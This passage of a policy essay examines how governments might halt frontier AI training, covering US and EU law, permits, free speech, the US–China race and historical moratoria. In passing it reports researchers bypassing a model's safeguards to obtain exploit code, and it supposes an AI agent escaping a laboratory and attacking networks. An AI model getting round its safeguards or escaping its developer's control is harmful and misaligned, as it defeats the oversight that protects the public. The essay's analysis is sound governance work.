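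The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, goes further into training. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment, and to prevent models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks these controls, an external auditor assesses them, and an independent board committee receives the reports. The accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method.

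The accord is also voluntary. The White House and the companies set dates for it at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards in place, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet. If an auditor found that a training run was out of control, the board could stop the run, but the accord gives the government no power to do so.

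State laws are binding, but they mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives no official the power to stop a training run. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning and RL, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by moving compute out of pretraining. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, so the law applies to models before release. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

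An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from training a covered model until they could carry out a "full shutdown", which included stopping the training itself. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In an essay from June 2026, Amodei groups both laws with Illinois's SB 315 as transparency legislation, which Anthropic supported because the evidence it produced could guide more precise rules later. Perez likewise concludes that state AI statutes in general impose duties to report, assess or disclose, but confer no power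 to interrupt a system.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will, which can happen during training. It must also assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, including those from development. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and ask a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

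The EU AI Act mainly gives regulators power over the European market. It exempts research, testing and development of a model before the developer puts it on the market. But the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its pretraining run, so a developer that intends to sell in Europe has to plan for the rules during training. A demand to reduce risk might arguably include a demand to stop further training of a model already on sale, though no court has tested this. Either way, a developer in California could keep training and give up its European customers.

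Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may run again. Perez studied how to stop systems already in operation, so even these seven may not give a government the power to halt training. The EU, for example, requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button so that people can interrupt them during use.

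In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require companies to report planned and current training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies did not have to wait for approval before training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Permits for power and buildings

An AI company needs no licence to train a model, but its data centre needs electricity and usually building and environmental permits. A government could try to halt training by cutting off the electricity or suspending the permits.

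Texas paused grid approvals for data centres in August 2026. This delays data centres that are waiting for power, but a developer whose cluster is already connected can keep training, and can benefit from the delay if its competitors are still in the queue. A grid rule also treats a data centre that stores hospital records much like one that trains frontier models, unless officials add an exemption.

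Texas has more direct power over newer sites. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, requires users of 75 megawatts or more that connect after that year to have equipment that lets the grid operator cut them off in a supply emergency. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips draws roughly 150 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment, so a new frontier data centre would easily meet the threshold. The state therefore requires a physical off-switch at some sites where companies could train frontier models, but only to protect the electricity supply to other users.

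Environmental permits have similar limits. In Memphis, xAI ran gas turbines to power its Colossus data centre for about a year before the county health department granted an air permit for 15 of them in July 2025. The department could have refused the permit because of the turbines' emissions, but it would have had weak grounds for refusing because the models were dangerous.

Under federal law, an agency's decision is arbitrary if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. An official who cut a developer's power or withheld its permit to stop training covertly would risk a lawsuit. The developer would have a better case than the drilling companies had in 2010, because Congress did intend the Interior Department to consider the dangers of drilling. These permits are more useful for slowing the growth of compute over several years than for stopping a particular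 run.

Perez would create a new emergency authority to order interruption at the infrastructure level, possibly through an order to the company that runs the data centre or cloud service. He would also require developers and operators to maintain a way to stop an agentic system at each point where someone could halt it. He has running agents in mind, but a legislature could write the power over data centres to cover training too.

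### Proposals for a power to block training

Proposals to let governments block AI models gained support during 2026, and their focus shifted from release towards training. In June, Amodei proposed that the government be able to block or deter dangerous deployments (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). According to The Decoder, he based the proposal on the FAA and argued that an AI model, like an aircraft, should pass a technical inspection before it is released. The rules would apply to developers that had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and met a test of commercial size.

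WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that in November Amodei proposed letting regulators block training as well, using capability thresholds to decide when. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) adds that companies would have to carry out a risk assessment whenever they started to develop a new model or deployed one internally. A federal agency or a government-licensed organisation would provide outside oversight.

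A regulator could apply such a threshold by testing checkpoints during the run and stopping it if one exceeded the threshold. Or it could test the developer's latest finished model and refuse permission for the next run until the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman seem to favour something like the second approach. In a post published on the same day as Amodei's essay, they wrote that progress beyond each capability threshold should require proof of sufficient safeguards. Testing checkpoints would catch unexpected capabilities sooner, but the regulator would need access to the run while it was in progress.

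Amodei also suggests a speed limit, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes as a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor. Anthropic will try a voluntary 14-day version, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Unlike the halts discussed so far, the speed limit would apply automatically to every model that met the definition, so no agency would have to find an emergency or defend its forecast in court. The developer could still pretrain the next model during the wait, but without the new model's help.

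None of this amounts to support for a general halt, and Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Critics doubt that even the narrower rules would work. The newsletter thezvi supports mandatory risk assessments but argues that a determined company could game them, because someone has to decide what a report must contain and whether it is good enough. It cites Anthropic, which wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping a separate policy. The same criticism applies to halts. If a halt depends on finding that safeguards are inadequate, the law has to define "adequate" tightly enough that a company cannot avoid the halt through careful wording in its reports.

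Members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. Perez thinks the phrase "kill switch" makes the problem sound like an engineering one, when the hard part is deciding who may use the switch, on what evidence, and who reviews the decision. A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, would focus on information. Lau and colleagues describe a revised version that would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build new models, and would override state laws only where those were less strict. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have gone much further with a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. The ban would have no conditions for restart, and the bill would have to define superintelligence before anyone had built it.

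Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses. In his executive order, Trump boasts of refusing to "stifle" innovation with burdensome regulation. Before 2029, a law giving the government power to block training would therefore probably need his agreement, or a shock large enough to win over many Republicans.

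An agency could not easily avoid Congress by stretching an old law. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point to the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic and political importance. They say emergency powers might permit restrictions on dangerous AI in a true emergency, but conclude that a licensing scheme set up in advance needs a new statute. They also worry that an agency bound by normal rule-making procedures would be too slow for AI.

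### Would a limit on training restrict speech?

Even a clear statute would have to comply with the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. Courts have sometimes treated software as speech, so a developer could argue that a halt prevents it from creating an expressive work. The developer would call the halt a prior restraint, a rule that blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints.

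The leading case concerned Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the 1990s. Export rules required him to get a licence before publishing it. A federal district court held in 1996 that his source code was speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, which means the opinion does not bind other courts. The government later relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place.

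Mark and Scher read the case as protecting code that people write to communicate with other people. They think training algorithms would probably qualify, because researchers read and discuss them. Weights probably would not, because they resemble object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which gives instructions to a computer and expresses little to a human reader. Chips and other hardware fall outside the First Amendment.

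If a court disagreed and treated model development as protected, Mark and Scher expect a licensing scheme to survive as an administrative prior restraint. Courts allow some systems of advance permission if the procedure is fair. When the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film-licensing law in 1965, it said a valid scheme must require the censor to justify a refusal and decide quickly, and must allow a prompt ruling by a judge. An AI agency could follow the same rules. Mark and Scher's scheme covers permission to train as well as permission to release weights or offer access online, but they focus mainly on release.

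Training should be somewhat easier to regulate than release. A developer that has to wait before a large run can still publish papers, write code and offer its existing models, while one that cannot release a model cannot show it to anyone. A FLOP limit also applies regardless of what the model would output, and courts are usually more lenient towards laws that regulate conduct for reasons unrelated to the content of speech. A limit based on capability could be harder to defend, particularly if the capability were explaining something, such as how to make a pathogen.

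A developer could reasonably counter that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP resembles the Minnesota tax on paper and ink that the Supreme Court struck down in 1983. The tax did not depend on what newspapers printed, but it singled out the press, and an exemption for smaller users meant that only a few large publishers paid. The developer could say that it needs compute as a newspaper needs ink, and that the threshold likewise singles out a few large companies. The government's best answer would be that Minnesota had no good reason for treating the press differently, whereas a compute threshold is based on risk. The government would need to support that answer with the kind of evidence that the Interior Department failed to give in its first drilling order.

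Restrictions on research would be much harder to defend. Mark and Scher believe a scheme to classify AI research would be a classic prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety, and a forecast about what later models might do could easily fail that test. Some advocates of a halt prefer broader regimes that would face this problem. *The Closing Window* proposes restricting research into training methods that would undermine its compute threshold, and in the United States that part of its regime would face the greatest constitutional risk.

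## Does national security argue for stopping or for continuing?

American officials closed factories in 1918 to save fuel for the war, and gold mines in 1942 to free workers and machines for war production. In the AI debate, officials cite national security as a reason to continue training, because they expect frontier AI to add to their country's military and economic strength. To them, halting it looks more like closing an aircraft factory in wartime than a gold mine.

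### The race argument

The argument for continuing starts from the claim that advanced AI brings strategic power. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, a February 2025 ChinaTalk interview, Amodei compared what AI companies are trying to build to a country of 10 million people, each as able as a Nobel Prize winner in any field. He expected such a system to speed up science and the economy, control swarms of drones and analyse intelligence. The second claim is that rival states will not stop building advanced AI. If both claims are right, a country that halts alone gives up its lead.

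President Trump takes this view. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Later that month he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The proposal also met criticism in China, where the Global Times, a state newspaper quoted by Alberto, called it an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

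Amodei wants a slower pace but shares part of the argument. His November essay gives three reasons for calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable": authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. Only the first is about national security. The newsletter thezvi interprets that reason as an objection to pausing while China continues, and calls on Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would, his objection is to the lack of an agreement. Otherwise, his position has to rest on the other two reasons.

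The first claim also assumes that a state will control what it builds. A system that escaped its developer's control would give that developer's government no advantage and might harm it before anyone else. A government that thought this likely would have much less reason to race.

Amodei has also argued that a lead makes caution possible. Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa* reports that, in the same 2025 interview, he proposed using export controls to keep the United States two years ahead of China and devoting part of that time to safeguards. He feared that if the two countries were level, nothing would stop either from pushing ahead. On this view, the question is how much of that lead a halt would use up.

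### How much of the lead would a halt use?

In his November essay, Amodei calls the six-week delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run "very substantial". He explains that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

In the simplest calculation, the leader makes no progress during a halt and its rivals continue at their old speed. The share of the lead lost is then the length of the halt divided by the length of the lead.

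| Length of halt | Effect on a 12-month lead | Effect on a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | Uses about 12% | Uses about 23% |
| 6 months | Uses 50% | Uses all of it |
| 12 months | Uses all of it | Rival moves 6 months ahead |

A six-week halt would probably leave most of the lead intact, but the six-month pause that the 2023 open letter asked for would use up at least half of it, and possibly all.

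The calculation probably overstates how much Anthropic's delay shortens the American lead, because the company's other research continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a pause, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Three days is less than 2% of a six-month lead. Amodei expects the smaller-scale work to make up some of the lost progress but far from all of it, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. If the AI Futures Project's estimate is right, the delay shortens the American lead very little, but it also gives the world very little extra time before dangerous models arrive, although Anthropic's engineers still get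 six more weeks to secure the run.

Whether rivals would continue at their old speed, the other assumption, depends on how much they learn from the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the American lead, now about six to seven months, would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow American work. They can follow it by training models on the answers of stronger ones (distillation), buying training data that has become cheaper, copying published methods or stealing secrets. The article calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader.

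Part of the estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It calculates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as the top Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation reduces that lead by roughly half. ChinaTalk acknowledges that the evidence for the distillation figure is thin.

A simple formula shows the effect of drafting on the cost of a halt:

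remaining lead = L − h × (1 − d)

Here L is the lead and h is the length of the halt, both in months, and d is the share of their usual progress that rivals lose during the halt because the leader has produced nothing new. With a seven-month lead and a six-month halt, the leader keeps one month of its lead if d is zero. If d is a quarter, an invented figure, the leader keeps two and a half months.

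A short halt would probably slow China only a little. A developer seven months behind still has seven months of American progress to learn from, so it would lose little until it had nearly caught up. Learning from American models may also be getting harder. Anthropic says that hiding its models' full reasoning and flagging suspicious requests has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects them to find ways around this. If the defences hold, a halt would slow China less, but the American lead should also grow.

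A limit on compute would reduce the American lead by less than a full stop would. If a sixteenfold compute advantage is worth 13 months, each of its four doublings is worth a little over three. American developers that gave up half of their compute would then lose about three months of their lead, if the relationship holds. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* values a tenfold advantage at one to two years, or between three and a half and seven months per doubling. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would use up a chunk of the American lead but probably not all of it. Its analysis covered limits like these and delayed releases, but not a long halt on all frontier training.

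For an American company that pauses alone, other American developers are closer rivals than Chinese ones. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back an earlier Mythos model from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. A government order that stopped every American developer at once would keep them from gaining on one another. The government could also tighten chip export controls during a halt to slow Chinese developers.

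### Pausing first, then negotiating

The AI Futures Project agrees that the American lead is short but concludes that the United States therefore probably needs an agreement with China. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the lead allows. He reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown could be enough.

The group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing to China. Meanwhile, it would look for ways to slow China down.

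A pause could use up the United States' lead over China during negotiations. If China expected to catch up in that time, it could drag out the talks, and the United States would have to decide when they had failed. On the other hand, American leaders who insist that China will never stop give Chinese leaders a reason to think the same about them. A short pause with a fixed end date would test China's intentions while limiting how much of its lead the United States could lose. It would still be risky, and riskier if the lead is closer to 6 months than 12.

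The US and Chinese governments have at least started talking about AI. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a continuing dialogue on AI and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. In November, Amodei welcomed the channel and the encouragement of further cooperation. On 1 December, the AI Futures Project was still arguing for the negotiations it wants.

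An incident channel puts no limit on training, but it could help after an accident. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese networks, American officials could use the channel to explain what had happened before China treated the attack as an act of war. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests that August. But the treaty followed years of separate negotiations, so the hotline is weak evidence that an incident channel would lead to limits on AI training.

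### The order against Fable and Mythos

The June 2026 order against Anthropic shows how national security powers can stop an AI product. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says their prompts got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the administration spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes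 to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that they did not explain.

Anthropic refused, and the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The ban on foreign nationals covered people living in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., but Anthropic's other models stayed available.

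David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the government's side. He said that a trusted partner had shown how to bypass the model's safeguards, that doing so made a cyber weapon operable, and that the government acted only after Anthropic declined to fix the flaw or pull the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities without any bypass. It later tested eight other models, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, and all could reproduce the exploit. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases of frontier models. It also wanted any power to block releases to follow a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

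The government did not publish the order or its legal basis, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted at the time. The legal basis became public on 16 June, when Bloomberg published the letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that it was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China, although the order covered foreigners from every country. It also cited a statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

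The essay questions whether either was enough. Export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But people who use Fable online see only its answers, not its weights or source code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could argue that foreigners can copy a model's abilities by distillation, but its rules already exempt one kind of software even though people can reverse-engineer it with much effort. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

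On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's new filter blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and a share of its compute for testing.

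The order is a weak precedent for halting training because it left Anthropic free to train new models. The race argument helps explain why the order did not cover training. Cutting off foreign users did not directly slow American research, and it denied Chinese developers a strong model to distil. A government that wants to stay ahead can therefore halt access for security reasons while opposing a halt to training.

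Export law could still interfere with training indirectly. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export controls, and some of the people who work with them at Anthropic are foreign nationals. If the government required a licence for each of them, it could badly disrupt a training run. But American citizens working in an American data centre export nothing, so they could continue the run without their foreign colleagues.

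### Security powers that compel supply

Less than four months before the government cut off Fable, it threatened to force Anthropic to supply its models. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until that Friday to allow the military unrestricted use of Claude. Otherwise the Pentagon would either cut ties with Anthropic and declare it a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act to make it adapt Claude to military needs, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). The Act, a Korean War law, lets the government direct private production for national defence.

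Anthropic resisted the Pentagon because it feared the military might use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which kept Claude out of Pentagon systems and contractors' defence work. A federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different rule, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

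A government can therefore cite national security to order a company to stop training or to order the same company to continue. A government that sees frontier models as military supplies would also be tempted to exempt military work from any halt. Rival states would notice the exemption and have less reason to stop their own programmes.

### Two weapons programmes that states did stop

Governments have sometimes stopped work they considered vital to security, even while facing a hostile rival. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing and asked others to do the same. That summer, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and agreed that a network of monitoring posts could detect most tests. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when treaty negotiations would begin.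 Both sides hurried to finish tests before the deadline, and the Soviet Union carried out two more in early November. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then stopped testing for almost three years.

No treaty bound the United States and the Soviet Union to their moratorium on nuclear testing. It was acceptable partly because each country could detect large atmospheric tests from far away and could resume testing if the other did. American officials also thought they were ahead in warhead design and that a mutual stop would help preserve their lead. Public fear of radioactive fallout gave leaders a political reason to act. Both countries also gave up less than it might seem, because they kept their weapons and went on making more. The American stockpile roughly tripled between 1958 and 1961.

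The Soviet Union ended the moratorium on 1 September 1961, two days after announcing that it would resume testing. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever, at about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, where the two sides could not agree on inspections.

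The moratorium shows that rivals can stop together before they have a treaty. It also shows the risk in the AI Futures Project's plan, which is that one side can prepare to restart while talks drag on. The Soviet Union could not have carried out so many tests so quickly without preparing them during the moratorium. An AI developer could likewise improve its methods and collect data during a halt, then start a large training run as soon as the halt ended.

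In November 1969, President Nixon renounced the use of biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to agree. He limited American research to defensive work such as vaccines and ordered existing stocks destroyed.

Nixon could give up biological weapons because his advisers thought they had little military value. They act slowly, depend on the weather and can spread to the side that uses them. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons were also cheap enough to help poorer countries threaten a superpower, so Washington gained if everyone considered them unacceptable.

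The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing such weapons, opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme. The treaty had no inspections that might have exposed this. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Yet the United States did not resume making biological weapons when it learned of the cheating, because it still had no use for them.

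A halt on frontier AI training would be closer to the nuclear moratorium, since leaders in Washington believe that a rival that kept training would gain real power. They would want China to stop too, and a way to verify that it had. A unilateral halt like Nixon's would become plausible if they came to believe, as he did about biological weapons, that the most capable models were likely to hurt the side that used them. Xataka reports that in February 2025 Amodei thought the evidence of danger was worrying but not strong enough to make two competing superpowers stop. The break-ins of 2026 have strengthened that evidence, but so far the two governments have responded only with talks and an incident channel.

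## Can the work move out of reach?

Critics say an AI developer facing a halt could carry on somewhere else. An oil company can't move its oilfield abroad, but a developer can send a partly trained model there because it is a set of files. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. A checkpoint for resuming training is several times larger, but it still fits on a few ordinary hard drives.

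To continue a frontier training run in reasonable time, though, someone with the files also needs tens of thousands of chips, a building that can power and cool them, and people who know how to run them.

### What moves and what stays

| Input | How easily it moves | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, checkpoints and code | In hours or days, as files | Company security, and possibly export rules |
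| Know-how and staff | In weeks or months | Visas, contracts and people's willingness to leave |
| Rented compute | In days, if another provider has a suitable cluster free | Few clusters are large enough, and most are busy |
| Chips | In weeks, by truck or aircraft | Export controls, and the shortage of places to plug them in |
| Large data centres | They stay, and a replacement usually takes a year or two | Construction, cooling equipment and permits |
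| Power supply | It stays, and a new grid connection can take years | Power stations, lines and transformers |
| Chip factories | They stay, and a new one takes three years or more | Specialised machines and experienced engineers |

Know-how has always been able to move, even in physical industries. Britain banned skilled textile workers from emigrating in the 1780s, but Samuel Slater memorised the design of its spinning machines, sailed to America in 1789 and had a mill running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790.

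Renting is the quickest way to move a training run, because the developer only has to send files to a provider that already has the chips. The provider can even be a competitor, as at the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, where Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner and Anthropic as the user. But a developer can only rent chips that somebody else is willing to give up, and its code may need months of work to run well on a different make of chip.

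The chip factories are the hardest to move. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. A country that wanted to attract halted developers could not quickly make its own chips for them.

Moving abroad also would not free an American company from American law. Congress could forbid American companies from training models above a threshold anywhere in the world, just as sanctions bind them wherever they do business. To escape the ban, the developers would have to form a new company in a country that had refused to join the halt, and find the money and chips to start again.

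### A few very large sites

The largest AI data centres are hard to overlook. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 first, with about 946 megawatts (MW) of power for computing equipment. By November, the New Carlisle site that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana had overtaken it with about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was third with about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

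These figures are estimates based on satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle could plausibly have between 740 and 1,450 MW. The order of the top three could also be wrong. The sites are still growing, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

Few companies train frontier models. They are the five American developers in Epoch AI's data on chip users and China's leading developers, which are some months behind. A government looking for frontier training runs would start with a list of perhaps a dozen companies and a few dozen buildings.

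Some physical industries are much harder to locate than a gigawatt data centre. In 2017 Ghana suspended all small-scale mining because illegal gold diggers were ruining its rivers, and it sent soldiers to enforce the order. Small teams with excavators and pumps kept digging in forests and along riverbanks, and the government lifted the suspension in December 2018 without having ended the illegal mining.

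Smaller AI sites are harder to find. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The rest is at sites Epoch AI has not yet catalogued, many of them probably below 100 MW. A government would find more of them, since it can demand records from power companies and chip sellers. But inspectors who know where a data centre is still don't know what its chips are computing.

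Developers could also build new sites in a country without a halt. Epoch AI finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a six-month halt would end before most replacements were ready. A developer that already has chips, power and an empty building could move faster. In 2024, xAI took about four months to turn a disused factory in Memphis into Colossus 1, with 100,000 chips. Bitcoin miners' sites could be used the same way, because they already have large power connections. Listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and other high-performance computing (Philpot 2026, *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*).

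### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

The closest test of halting computation involved bitcoin mining in China in 2021. Mining machines compete to guess a number that, when put through a set calculation, gives a result that meets the network's rule. The owner of the machine that succeeds first earns new bitcoins. The network's hashrate is the total number of guesses its machines make per second. Miners measure it in exahashes per second (EH/s), and one exahash is a billion billion guesses.

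In May 2021 a committee of China's State Council called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading, citing financial risks. Provinces then closed the mines, partly by cutting their electricity. Sichuan, for example, ordered the closure of 26 suspected mining projects on 18 June and gave power companies two days to disconnect them.

At first the ban seemed to work completely. The global hashrate fell by 38% in June, roughly matching China's share before the ban (Rauchs, 2021, *Geographic shift*). Mining pools, the groups through which miners combine their guesses and share the rewards, reported almost no activity in mainland China in July and August.

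It took about six months for the rest of the world to replace the mining capacity China had closed. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) puts the network's low point at 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021. By 21 December the hashrate was back to 194 EH/s, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248. Between April and August 2021, the American share of the global hashrate rose from 16.8% to 35.4%, Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1% and Russia's from 6.8% to 11%. Part of these increases reflects the smaller global total, but American capacity also grew, from 26 EH/s in June to 43 in August and 71 the following January.

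Mining also reappeared in China. The table combines figures from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, including those in *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus*, with a 2026 estimate from Philpot, who works for the mining-services company Luxor.

| Date | China's share of global Bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021, before the ban | 46% |
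| July and August 2021 | Reported as zero |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% |

The jump from zero to 22% in a single month is suspicious, because nobody could have found or built that many hidden sites so quickly. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks it more likely that many miners had never stopped, but had hidden their location from the pools during the crackdown and became less careful afterwards. Because miners can hide their location, every figure in the table is somewhat unreliable. Estimates for other countries also vary widely by method. Philpot puts the United States at 36.7% of global mining, while Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* gives a survey figure of 75.4%, which it calls a likely overstatement because so many American firms took part.

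China's ban on Bitcoin mining clearly reduced the country's share without ending mining there. China now has 115 exahashes per second (EH/s), twice what the entire world had at the low point in June 2021, although today's machines compute far more hashes with the same electricity. Officials in Xinjiang are still closing hidden mines five years later. In Venezuela, estimated mining rose by about a fifth in one quarter of 2026, although the government had just reaffirmed a total ban. Philpot attributes the increase to the state doing most of the mining itself while enforcing the ban against private operators.

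China's ban may still have been worthwhile for China if the aim was to protect its own financial system and power grid. A halt on AI training would usually be meant to reduce a danger to everyone, so it would achieve little if the work resumed abroad within six months. Some drilling companies likewise sent their rigs to other countries during the 2010 moratorium.

### Why training is harder to move than mining

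Cryptocurrency mining machines hardly need to communicate because each makes its guesses independently, so a hundred machines in separate sheds earn about as much as a hundred in one hall. A hidden miner with a tenth of the equipment still earns a tenth of the money, whereas a developer with a tenth of the chips for a frontier model has to train for ten times as long or settle for a weaker model.

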